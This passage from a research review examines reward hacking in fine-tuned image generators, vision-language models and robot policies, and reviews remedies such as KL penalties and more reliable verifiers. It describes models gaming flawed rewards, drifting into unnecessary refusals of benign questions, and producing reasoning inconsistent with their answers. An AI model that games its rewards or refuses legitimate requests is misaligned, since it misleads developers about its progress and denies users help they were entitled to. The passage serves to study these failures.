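He and colleagues tested the diagnosis more directly by removing the division by the standard deviation when training the generator that renders text, whose reward came from a text-recognition program. Ordinary GRPO raised text accuracy from 58% to 93%, but all six measures of quality and diversity fell. Without the division, accuracy reached 92% and all six measures fell less. The change recovered about half of the loss in Aesthetic Score but only about an eighth of the loss in HPSv3, a newer preference score. Dividing by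 the standard deviation evidently makes hacking worse, but a generator can exploit a flawed reward without it.

Random errors did little harm in Pref-GRPO, as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. When Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the comparisons, the benchmark result fell only from 69.5% to 67.9%. But a small, consistent preference for saturated colours pushes the generator toward them in every group.

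Comparing every pair takes more computing time. With eight pictures per prompt, calculating the rewards for one training step took 7 seconds instead of 3. With 16 pictures it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### Following the score's gradient

With GRPO, developers have to generate pictures to find out which ones score higher. If the reward model is a neural network whose score varies smoothly, they can instead compute the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker. They then trace this effect back through the generator's calculations and adjust its weights in the direction that raises the score fastest.

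This is efficient, but attackers use the same calculation to fool image classifiers. A small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ alters its score by roughly

$$r(x+\delta)-r(x)\approx\nabla r(x)\cdot\delta.$$

A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture consists of 786,432 numbers. If an invisible change to each number raises the score by one millionth, the changes together raise it by about 0.79. The gradient directly specifies the right combination of changes, which random trial and error would be unlikely to find.

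Hong and colleagues recount that DRaFT, a gradient method from 2023, sometimes produced less varied pictures with patterns typical of the reward model. They also cite a 2024 hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because they directly access the reward's gradient. Their own generators were trained without that gradient and still exploited their rewards, so avoiding it is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

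Reward hacking also depends on which denoising steps are trained. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that training on PickScore's gradient only during the late steps caused significantly more hacking, according to human ratings of pictures from 200 prompts. The paper suggests that the generator overfitted to PickScore's bias toward smooth pictures. Training on all the steps still led to considerable hacking because it included the late ones.

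Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack. They measure how "sharp" a reward is around a picture:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

This is the largest drop in score that a change smaller than $\rho$ can cause, averaged over pictures. If a barely visible change sharply lowers a high score, the score probably didn't reflect anything a person would value.

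They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the gradient of HPS and tracked this measure of sharpness. PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall as the reward became sharper, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This is limited evidence that sharpness caused the declines, because all of these quantities change during training and could be correlated for that reason alone.

The proposed remedy, RSA-FT, trains the generator on the score of an altered picture instead of the original. It changes the picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score most, makes a similar change to the generator's weights, and computes the training gradient at that point. As a result, the generator gets little reward for pictures whose high scores would disappear under such small changes.

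RSA-FT improved all four gradient methods that Kim and Sim tried on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The clearest case is AlignProp. On one set of prompts, AlignProp alone raised HPS, the training reward, from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.6 to 20.2, a sign of mild hacking. With RSA-FT, HPS reached 32.0 and PickScore 21.5. Because HPS rose so much further, RSA-FT must also have made the optimisation more effective, which may explain some of the improvement in PickScore. Kim and Sim consider their human evaluation, which had 17 participants, too small for firm conclusions.

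### What it costs to stay close to the original model

The other common safeguard is a penalty for departing from the original generator, usually based on KL divergence. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at each denoising step grows with

$$\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2,$$

where $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the directions in which the new and original models would change the unfinished picture $x_t$.

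*PRDP* (2024) reports that a generator trained without a KL penalty on an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt produced similar pictures for every prompt. The paper's own method, also called PRDP, includes a KL penalty and produced pictures that still matched their prompts, but it also trains the generator differently.

Liu and colleagues found something similar when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore. Without a penalty, individual pictures kept their quality, but their variety collapsed. With a well-chosen penalty, the generator reached a similar reward and kept its variety, but needed longer training. They conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping would, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that the two had similar effects on language models.

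The penalty reduced the gain in PickScore by only about a tenth. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports a PickScore of 22.34 for the starting model, 23.41 for Flow-GRPO without the penalty, and 23.31 with it. The penalty had a larger effect on Aesthetic Score, which rose from 5.39 to 6.15 without it but only to 5.92 with it.

He and colleagues found a larger downside when they trained on rewards that a program calculates. The rewards were text accuracy and GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects. The researchers fixed the length of the runs and ran plain GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

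| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

(The first HPSv3 and diversity columns belong to the generators trained on text accuracy, the others to those trained on GenEval.)

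The ordinary penalty preserved picture quality and most of the diversity, but the generator learned less of the task in the same number of steps. The penalty can also keep a generator from gaining abilities that the original model lacks. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained generators to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. Training raised the success rate from the original model's 1% to 28% without a penalty, but only to 9% with a strong one.

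GARDO penalises only about 10% of the pictures, those that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. It also updates the reference model from time to time so that the generator can keep moving away from where it started. Good pictures that differ from the rest of their group get extra credit. In the counting test, the generator trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time.

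GARDO can only flag a picture if the other reward models rank it lower, so a picture with a duplicated limb could escape the penalty if those models don't mark it down. In Hong and colleagues' test, Aesthetic Score gave the picture with the artefact a higher score than the clean one more often than the reverse, and ImageReward scored the artefact higher in almost a third of the pairs.

A penalty strength that suits one generator can ruin another. In experiments with DRaFT, *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a setting of 10 gave high-quality pictures with the larger SDXL model, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Testing each setting requires a separate training run, which took 32 GPU-hours in these experiments.

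In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual penalty can penalise a generator for taking a different route to the same range of pictures, because it compares the denoising steps of the fine-tuned and original models. They keep a penalty of this kind for stability but add a reward based on the finished pictures. In one version, a picture gets a lower reward if it closely resembles others from the same prompt. In tests on GenEval and text accuracy, their method increased diversity by up to 29% compared with KL penalties at the same task reward, and the pictures drifted no further from the original model's. With a preference score such as HPS, the generator would still be rewarded for oversaturated colours, though the method could increase the penalty for each further step in that direction.

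## Do larger models and visual checks stop reward hacking?

Developers also train VLMs themselves with reinforcement learning, to make them better at answering questions about images. The reward then scores the text of each answer, but text alone can't show whether the model used the image. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested two possible remedies, training a larger model and adding a check on the visual evidence.

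Most of the rewards in these experiments are fixed rules that check for certain words. Only one experiment, on questions about charts, uses a VLM for part of the reward. The results therefore mostly concern simple automatic rewards rather than vision-language rewards.

### Answer or refuse

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each question came with an image, and the model had to decide whether to answer or refuse. Another VLM, Qwen3.5-397B, had labelled each question and written a reference response, which was a normal answer for questions labelled benign, a refusal for those labelled risky, and an answer with a safety note for those labelled ambiguous.

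The researchers first trained the models to imitate 2,439 reference responses. They then trained them by reinforcement learning with GRPO on 649 benign and risky questions and tested them on another 320.

The "outcome-only" reward scores the decision to answer or refuse, which a program detects by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". (Other researchers use the same term for rewards that check the final answer, which this one doesn't.) The "answer-aware" reward uses slightly different scores for the decision, counts them at half weight, and adds

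$$k = 3\sqrt{c},$$

where $c$ is the share of the reference response's words that appear in the model's response. The table shows the scores for the decision, before halving.

| Question | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

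Both rewards also subtract 0.01 per word, penalise heavy repetition, and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words.

The outcome-only reward is highest for the right decision on both benign and risky questions, but it favours refusal when the model is unsure. If $p$ is the probability that a question is risky, refusing has an expected reward of $3p-1.5(1-p)$ and answering has the negative of that, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is above one third. Since 36% of the training questions are risky, a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would get a slightly higher average reward by refusing everything than by answering everything.

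The outcome-only reward also ignores the content of an answer. On a benign question, a vague six-word reply earns 1.54 points, while a helpful 100-word answer earns 0.60 because of the length penalty. The answer-aware reward can reverse this order. If the long answer contains half of the reference's words and the short one contains 5%, the long answer earns about 1.72 points and the short one about 1.21.

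### What the measures count

The evaluator was Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger VLM from the same family as the trained models. It received the image, the question, the risk label, the reference and the model's response, and marked the response as hacking if, for example, it was generic, refused unnecessarily, or was much more cautious than the reference. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses marked as hacking. It counts bad responses whatever their cause, including any that the model would have given before reinforcement learning.

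To isolate the effect of training, Yao and colleagues calculate a "newly rewarded failure rate":

$$P\big(\text{hacking}\;\big|\;r(y_{\text{new}})>r(y_{\text{old}})\big).$$

Some responses earned more proxy reward than the model's response to the same question before reinforcement learning. The hacking rate among these responses exceeded the overall rate in several settings, including the 2B and 32B models under both rewards. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures.

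The measure doesn't establish that, because it ignores whether the old response was already a failure. Suppose 60 of 100 responses earn a higher reward after training, and 30 of those 60 are reward hacking, as are 10 of the other 40. The hacking rate is then 40% overall and 50% among the responses whose reward rose. Both rates would be the same if all 40 failures had existed before training and 30 of them had only become shorter. A more direct measure would be the share of questions on which a good response turned into a bad one.

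A third measure comes closer to this. The evaluator scored the old and new responses from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted how often the new score was lower.

### Larger models hacked less, up to a point

The next table gives the hacking rates in percent for benign and risky questions.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |

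Under the outcome-only reward, nearly all of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion, the largest size, 54.9% of responses still scored lower than before reinforcement learning. That share was less than a percentage point smaller than at 8 billion, a difference of two or three responses out of 320. The average score at 32 billion fell by 0.64 points.

The answer-aware reward raised the average score at every model size, but 26.4% of the 32B model's responses got worse, as did between 35% and 42% of each smaller model's. The share didn't fall steadily with size, and was highest for the 8B model (41.7%). Larger models may also have given fewer bad responses before reinforcement learning, which would lower their hacking rate without making them harder to corrupt.

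Adding ambiguous questions raised the 2B model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward from 42.6% to 48.1%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gives 1.5 points more for refusing these questions even though the reference response is an answer. But the rate rose almost as much, from 25.5% to 30.6%, under the answer-aware reward, which favours answering. The researchers added ambiguous questions to both the training and test sets, so part of the increase may just reflect harder questions.

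Experiments with text-only models don't support using larger models as a general remedy for reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a checklist, and the reward depended on how many items it credited. Every 25 training steps, three stronger judges rechecked the items that a model had newly gained credit for. An item counted as wrongly credited only if all three rejected it.

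At the first check, about 39% of the credits that training had added were wrong. By the end of training, this share had risen by about 25 percentage points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike, although the larger models satisfied more checklist items according to the stronger judges.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking increased with size, from 48% for a 7B text model to 65% for a 14B one. Rates were similar across Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so hacking wasn't limited to one model family. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, draws no general conclusion about the effect of size from such comparisons because the models also differ in training, prompting and tasks.

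The type of exploit may explain the disagreement. Even a 2B model can refuse a question, so a larger model is only slightly better at that exploit, but it is also better at answering well. But if an exploit requires working out what an evaluator checks, extra ability could help a model find it. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tests it.

### Three learning algorithms

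Yao and colleagues also compared GRPO with two other algorithms, RLOO and DAPO, using a reward designed to be exploited. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further penalty for responses over 15 words. The reward did not depend on whether the question was risky.

GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at the three model sizes tested, and RLOO's was between 67% and 68%. DAPO resembles GRPO but limits each update differently. Its hacking rate fell as model size increased, from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. The researchers recommend GRPO when a developer doesn't know how reliable a reward is.

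They attribute GRPO's result to the way it rescales rewards within each group of responses. RLOO instead compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j,$$

where $G$ is the number of responses. If one of eight responses is the exact refusal sentence and the others earn −1, RLOO gives that sentence an advantage of 6, and GRPO gives it about 2.65. If no response contains a refusal and one earns −1 while seven slightly longer ones earn −1.5, RLOO gives the shorter response an advantage of only 0.5. GRPO gives it 2.65 again. With GRPO, the refusal sentence therefore has to compete with much less important differences.

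This explains why GRPO learned the exploit more slowly, but it doesn't make GRPO safer in general. In image generators, the same rescaling made reward hacking worse. The test reward also gives no credit for good answers, so the least effective algorithm is bound to look the most robust. With an ordinary reward, slow learning could delay real improvement as much as it delays the exploit. Comparing the algorithms at the same proxy reward, rather than after the same amount of training, would be more informative.

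### Rewarding visual evidence

The third kind of reward, "evidence-aware", adds a check on what the response says about the image. In the safety experiment, this check uses keywords. Before training, Qwen3.5-397B lists the objects, people and actions in each image, about 19 items on average. The reward then adds

$$0.75\sqrt{\text{share of the list mentioned}}\;-\;1.6\times\text{share of unsupported words}$$

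to the answer-aware reward. A word counts as unsupported if it appears in neither the list nor the reference response, with short and very common words left out.

A model can increase this reward by naming objects. Suppose a response has 20 content words, half of them unsupported, and mentions nothing on the list. If the model appends 19 one-word objects from the list, it gains 0.75 points for evidence. It also gains 0.39 because the unsupported words now make up a smaller share of the response, and loses 0.19 for length. The reward rises by 0.95 even though the answer hasn't improved. The reward also treats a correct description as unsupported if it uses words that aren't on the list.

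Adding the keyword check raised the hacking rate slightly at every model size. The rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% for the 2B model and by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points for the others. On 320 questions, 2.2 points is only seven responses. Chance is a less likely explanation because the rate rose for all four models, but they answered the same questions, so their results aren't fully independent.

In the chart experiment, Qwen3-VL-235B replaced the keyword check. It used the image, the question and the response to judge whether the image supported the response's main claims. Grounded responses gained 1 point, partly grounded ones gained 0.25, and ungrounded ones lost 1. Replacing the keyword check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

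Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable, and say they changed only the verifier. But they also changed the task, testing the keyword check on questions about whether to refuse and the VLM on charts, where hacking was much rarer to begin with. The formulas also differ because the keyword version has a separate penalty for unsupported words. To isolate the effect of the verifier, they would have needed to test both checks on both tasks.

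The measurement is also circular, because Qwen3-VL-235B both provided the chart reward and evaluated the results. According to the paper's evaluation appendix, the evaluator was never used during training, but this is true only of the safety experiments. If Qwen3-VL-235B misread a bar at 60 as 40, a model that learned to write "40" would get the grounding reward and could then pass the evaluation. However, the evaluator received a different prompt and a reference response, which would catch some of these errors.

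The appendix contains no independent measure to settle the matter. The same model does both kinds of evaluation, and nobody compared its results with human labels. Its published criteria for hacking mostly concern refusals and generic answers, and none clearly covers a specific answer that misdescribes a chart. Accuracy was an obvious alternative, and Yao and colleagues used it for another chart reward, which scored only the format of the response. That reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. For the grounding check, they report only the hacking rate.

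### Studies with human labels

Mahmoud and colleagues provide better evidence that a more reliable verifier reduces hacking, because they kept the questions, checklists and training settings the same. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new credits on medical questions that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21% instead of climbing. The stronger verifier gave about one seventh as many false credits but made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only part of a requirement.

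The three judges behind these figures agreed reasonably well with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels in each field, scoring around 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and failures equally. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also improved after training with the stronger verifier. With the weaker one, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. These results all concern text, so they don't show whether a VLM can check images reliably enough.

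Two papers compare such judges with people. In *R^3* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, the VLM that supplied the reward agreed with the majority of three annotators on 90 of 100 responses. Individual annotators agreed with it on an average of 94.7. But the responses came from the model before it had trained against that judge. In *RECAP* (2026), judges rated how well a model's reasoning drew on the image, and their agreement with the human majority was only 72%. Judging whether an explanation rests on visual evidence seems to be harder than judging whether an answer is right.

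Semantic checks can also introduce new exploits. *Perception-R1* (2025) used a language model to score responses on whether they included each known fact about an image. Adding this score to the reward made responses more repetitive and harmed the trained model's reasoning, so the method needs a penalty for repetition. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that VLM judges favor more informative answers, a bias that could have a similar effect in training.

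*Faithful GRPO* (2026) uses a VLM to check each sentence of the reasoning against the image. It also compares the image regions the model points to with the correct ones, a check that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It treats grounding as a constraint on training rather than a bonus that a high score elsewhere could outweigh. Both grounding and answer accuracy improved compared with ordinary GRPO, which supports the use of semantic checks.

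### Right answers without looking

Even a reward that correctly checks every final answer may not teach a VLM to use the image. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) tested this by hiding the images during training. After the model had learned the required answer format, ordinary training raised its score on the MMK12 benchmark by 21.2 points, and training without images raised it by 19.1. On MathVerse, the gains were 9.6 and 3.9 points. The gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of the questions' text, so the model was apparently learning from clues in the wording.

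*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that a 3B model improved at geometry with blank images. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues list bypassing the image in this way among the main patterns in multimodal models. The extra accuracy is real, so it isn't hacking if the user wants only correct answers, but it becomes a problem when developers take the higher score as evidence that the model has improved at interpreting images.

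A model's written reasoning can also stop matching its answers. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about counting and spatial relations. The model received 1 point for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for the format alone. Its accuracy rose during training, but its reasoning increasingly supported a different answer from the one it gave. In an example from another part of the paper, a model counts one curtain in its reasoning, then correctly answers "two".

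A text-only judge, Qwen3-32B, measured this consistency. Three people independently labelled each of 600 examples, and the judge's labels matched the majority label on 91.8% of them. Most of the judge's errors made the models look less consistent than they were. The human labels confirm that the mismatch exists, but they don't show whether the reasoning describes the image correctly.

Zhao and colleagues tried to make the model more robust by adding hints, either captions or opening lines of reasoning, to some training questions. Half the hints were right and half were wrong. The model became better at ignoring wrong captions, but its reasoning still drifted. They then rewarded an answer only if it was correct and matched the reasoning, which kept the two consistent. But when they combined this reward with the hints, training collapsed onto a shortcut in which the model followed the correct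 hints and earned the full reward without needing to compare them with the image.

False captions and false opening lines of reasoning also misled models from another family, InternVL3, though Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the reinforcement learning on them. Commercial models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro were misled less often, and their reasoning matched their answers more closely. Their developers don't disclose enough about them for readers to tell whether size is the reason.

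The researchers also found that results varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data. Yao and colleagues found differences of two or three percentage points, which could easily be smaller than this variation, and they report no repeated runs.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) changes the training questions instead of the verifier. It describes tasks in which a model must find the right object in the image to answer correctly and earn the reward. Models trained on these tasks improved at locating objects, including in types of question they hadn't practised. With ordinary questions, long training could make models worse at locating objects even while their benchmark scores stayed higher.

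## Does following the instruction amount to doing what the user wanted?

Suppose a user tells a household robot to put the coffee on the table, and the reward comes from a VLM that always judges correctly whether the robot has done so. The robot carries a full mug in from the kitchen and puts it on the table, and the VLM correctly outputs a reward of 1.

The user could still be unhappy. The robot may have spilled coffee on the rug or pushed a laptop off the table to make room. These are side effects, changes to the world that the instruction doesn't mention. The manner of execution may also have been a problem if the robot banged the mug down or swung it past a child's face, though the final scene can look normal. Or the instruction may have been ambiguous, and the robot acted on the wrong reading when the user wanted the jar of instant coffee. Users also differ in what satisfies them, and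 some would want the mug on a coaster.

Each problem requires different information. A judge can detect a spill by comparing the room before and after. It needs video, and sometimes a force sensor, to detect rough handling. But no recording of the robot shows which coffee the user meant or whether this user cares about coasters.

*Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou et al., 2024) distinguishes the set $S_g$ of all situations that satisfy an instruction from the subset $S_g^*$ that also satisfy common human preferences. A reward based only on the instruction treats all of $S_g$ alike, including the undesirable situations in $S_g \setminus S_g^*$.

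Training may favour behaviour that follows the instruction but isn't what the user wanted, because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for delivering coffee is worth 0.67 after a careful 40-step trip, but 0.82 after a hasty 20-step trip that spills some of it.

### Successes that nobody would want

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between following an instruction and doing what the user wanted in a simulator. In one of its 97 tasks, a robot arm has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a white bottle leans against the can. If the robot just moves the can, the bottle falls, but the can still reaches the plate and the attempt counts as a success. The safe solution is to move the bottle first. The success check reads the objects' positions directly from the simulator, so it is close to a perfect judge of whether the robot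 followed the instruction.

Four existing robot policies succeeded in 34% of attempts, and about 71% of those successes violated the task's safety condition. The share was about 87% for hazards in the starting scene, like the bottle, and 84% for unsafe end states, such as an orange that rolls off its plate. It was 51% for hazards along the way, such as knocking over a stack of cans.

We can infer little about ordinary homes from these rates, because every task was designed to include an unsafe shortcut. The policies also hadn't been trained with this success check as their reward, so the results show which behavior it would reward but not how training on it would change a policy.

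Policies that succeed more often aren't necessarily safer. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), eighteen policies averaged 94.7% success on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, but only 68.3% on safety. In another comparison, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, yet the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%, so the more successful policies produced more unsafe successes in total.

Success is also a weak guide to how well the robot carried out the task. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts rated recordings of real robots from 1 to 10, considering task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and speed. Task success had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with the average rating, whereas each expert's ratings correlated with those of the other experts at 0.91 on average. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a yes-or-no label can't fully match a ten-point scale.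 In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), annotators rated most of one policy's successes at picking up objects as high quality, but most of its successes at moving one object near another as low quality.

### Can a VLM notice what a user would dislike?

Guan and colleagues tested whether a VLM could critique robot behaviour. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks. For safety and convenience, most show a person using a grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. They made 114 test cases, each pairing a video of the task done well with one that reaches the goal in an undesirable way, for example by dripping pasta sauce on the counter.

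GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, received up to 30 frames from each video and listed anything undesirable. It identified 69% of the problems people had marked in the bad videos (recall), and 62% of its criticisms of those videos were valid (precision).

GPT-4V's most common error was describing events that hadn't happened. The researchers counted 116 such errors in 262 criticisms. Since only about 99 criticisms were invalid, some of the invented events were probably details, such as a false cause, in otherwise valid criticisms. GPT-4V seldom misjudged what people would mind, and it objected to something harmless in only two cases. In one of them, a robot let go of scissors that a person was already holding firmly.

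The researchers then had people check whether the events described in each criticism had happened, and told GPT-4V which ones had not. The table shows the results in percent.

| Critic | Recall | Precision | Good videos without criticism | Bad videos without criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V alone | 69.4 | 62.2 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4V with human checks | 62.8 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 21.9 |

Without the checks, GPT-4V found problems in nearly every video. A reward given whenever GPT-4V reported no problems would have gone to 7 of the 114 good videos and 8 of the 114 bad ones, so it would not have encouraged good behavior.

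The critic separated good videos from bad ones much better with the checks. But GPT-4V mostly deleted criticisms that people had identified as false, so much of the improvement depended on human judgment. An automatic checker would make mistakes of its own. This kind of check also can't add problems that GPT-4V missed. For roughly every four good videos that went uncriticised, one bad video did too, and a policy could learn the behaviour in those bad videos.

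Guan and colleagues argue that GPT-4V's main weakness was its vision rather than its knowledge of what people dislike. When they replaced each bad video with a written account of what happened, GPT-4 located and explained the problem in 110 of 114 cases. They acknowledge that the account makes the job easier, since a person who writes that sauce dripped on the counter has already picked out the important event.

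Comparisons also worked better than individual criticisms. GPT-4V picked the good video over the bad one 96% of the time. When both videos were good or both were bad, it still picked one and invented a flaw in the other. A reward model trained on comparisons, as in RL-VLM-F, could learn from the correct preferences if the invented ones had no consistent bias.

The criticisms were less useful as advice. After a complaint that sauce had dripped on the counter, a program controlling a real robot changed the spoon's route instead of letting the sauce drip into the jar first. Reinforcement learning depends less on such advice because it mainly needs a reliable score.

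### Newer critics

GPT-4V is nearly three years old, and more recent tests measure somewhat different abilities. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 which of two frames showed more progress. The frames came either from a single successful attempt, a short time apart, or from the same moment in a successful and a failed attempt. Gemini was right 54.7% of the time on eight simulated kitchen tasks and 55.4% on real robot recordings, barely better than guessing.

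A model with 7 billion parameters reached 93.6% and 90.0% after fine-tuning on the robot policies' own successes and failures, so the images contained enough information in most cases. However, this tested progress towards the goal. Gemini might do better at noticing side effects, because a puddle on a rug is much easier to see than a gripper one millimetre out of place.

Liu and colleagues' test comes closer to judging how the robot carried out the task. Without fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter VLM's ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.01). The best fine-tuned model reached 0.81, and 0.75 on types of task it hadn't trained on. These models also received a summary of the robot's joint movements, so they didn't have to judge smoothness from images alone. Part of the correlation probably comes from recognising failed attempts, which made up 37% of the recordings. The researchers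 tested only small open models, and a large commercial one might need less training.

### What a better model can supply

Rocamonde and colleagues, who trained the kneeling humanoid, expect larger and more capable VLMs to overcome most of the limitations they observed. But they warn that the reward will be misspecified if the text doesn't contain enough information about what the user intends. They expect this risk to be greater for complex tasks that are hard to describe in a single prompt.

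These views are compatible because nearly everyone shares some unstated preferences, while others are personal. A VLM can learn the shared ones from its training data, such as not wanting coffee on the rug. GPT-4's success with written accounts suggests that models already had much of this knowledge in 2024. Better vision would then let them apply it to video.

Personal preferences are harder to infer. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who wants plates stacked by colour and the robot kept well away from an expensive espresso machine. Even a stronger VLM can't infer these preferences from the instruction "clean the countertop" alone, though it might guess them from other evidence, such as how the user left the plates last time.

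Common sense doesn't settle trade-offs either. Nearly everyone dislikes both spills and slow robots, but people differ in how much longer they would wait to avoid a spill.

A developer could tell the VLM to penalise anything a typical user would dislike. This would cover many side effects without the developer having to list them, but it would also give the VLM more chances to be wrong. GPT-4V, for example, would have penalised almost every good video.

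### Asking the user

For complex tasks, Rocamonde and colleagues suggest specifying the reward in several steps, for instance with a VLM that discusses the task with the user. They didn't test this idea.

Dialogue seems best suited to ambiguity, where the answer to a quick question such as "The mug or the jar?" removes the problem. It is less suited to side effects, because the user may not think of the bottle until it falls. To ask about the bottle, the VLM would have to detect it and infer that it matters, which is much the same ability that a good critic needs.

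The policy also has to be able to use the answer. Luo and colleagues repeated their SafeStage tests with more detailed instructions. Adding a general request to work safely raised the rate of safe success only from 9.8% to 10.1%. Another version described the specific hazard, for example by telling the robot not to move the can until the bottle was somewhere safe. That is about as much as a user could contribute in a conversation, but safe success fell to 5.9% and overall success from 34% to 22%.

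The researchers hadn't trained these policies on SafeStage tasks, and the policies may have been unable to follow the longer instructions, so the result doesn't rule out using dialogue to specify a reward. If the judge received the sentence about the bottle, it could withhold the reward whenever the bottle fell, and the policy could learn to move it first. This would work only if the judge detected the fall and the policy sometimes moved the bottle by chance.

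### Showing the robot what to do

Demonstrations can convey requirements that a user wouldn't think to mention. When Gumbsch and colleagues used demonstrations to rewrite a judge's instruction, the new wording required the gripper to let go of the lid.

But a demonstration doesn't show which of its details matter. A user who always carries the mug around the left side of the sofa might do so because of the cat or just out of habit. Successful examples also reveal little about mistakes. Sudhakar and colleagues found that a critic trained only on successes was 26% less accurate at distinguishing successful from failed attempts than one trained on both.

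Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that a robot's learned representation may not capture what people care about, such as the angle of a coffee mug. If an image embedding doesn't encode that angle, no reward computed from the embedding alone can penalise tilting the mug.

### Learning one user's preferences

Tian and colleagues use a person's feedback to change the embedding itself. In their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), the user ranks videos in groups of three. RAPL then adjusts an image network so that the distances between videos fit the rankings. For a ranking of $i$ above $j$ above $k$, training raises

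$$\frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two videos in the network's embedding. This moves $j$ closer to $i$ than $k$ is. To calculate $d$, RAPL finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video to those of the other, a technique called optimal transport.

The reward comes from matching the robot's video to a demonstration that the user likes:

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t),\phi(o^+_{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

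Here $\phi(o_t)$ is the embedding of the robot's frame at step $t$, $\phi(o^+_{t'})$ is the embedding of a demonstration frame, $c$ is the cost of matching the two, and $\mu^*$ gives the weight of each match. The reward is higher when the robot's behaviour resembles the demonstration in the ways that affected the user's rankings.

In a simple simulated task, a robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. Robots trained with RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time, similar to those trained on the user's true reward. Another method, which had learned from 500 demonstrations how to measure progress, gave high rewards for pushing the object straight through the zone.

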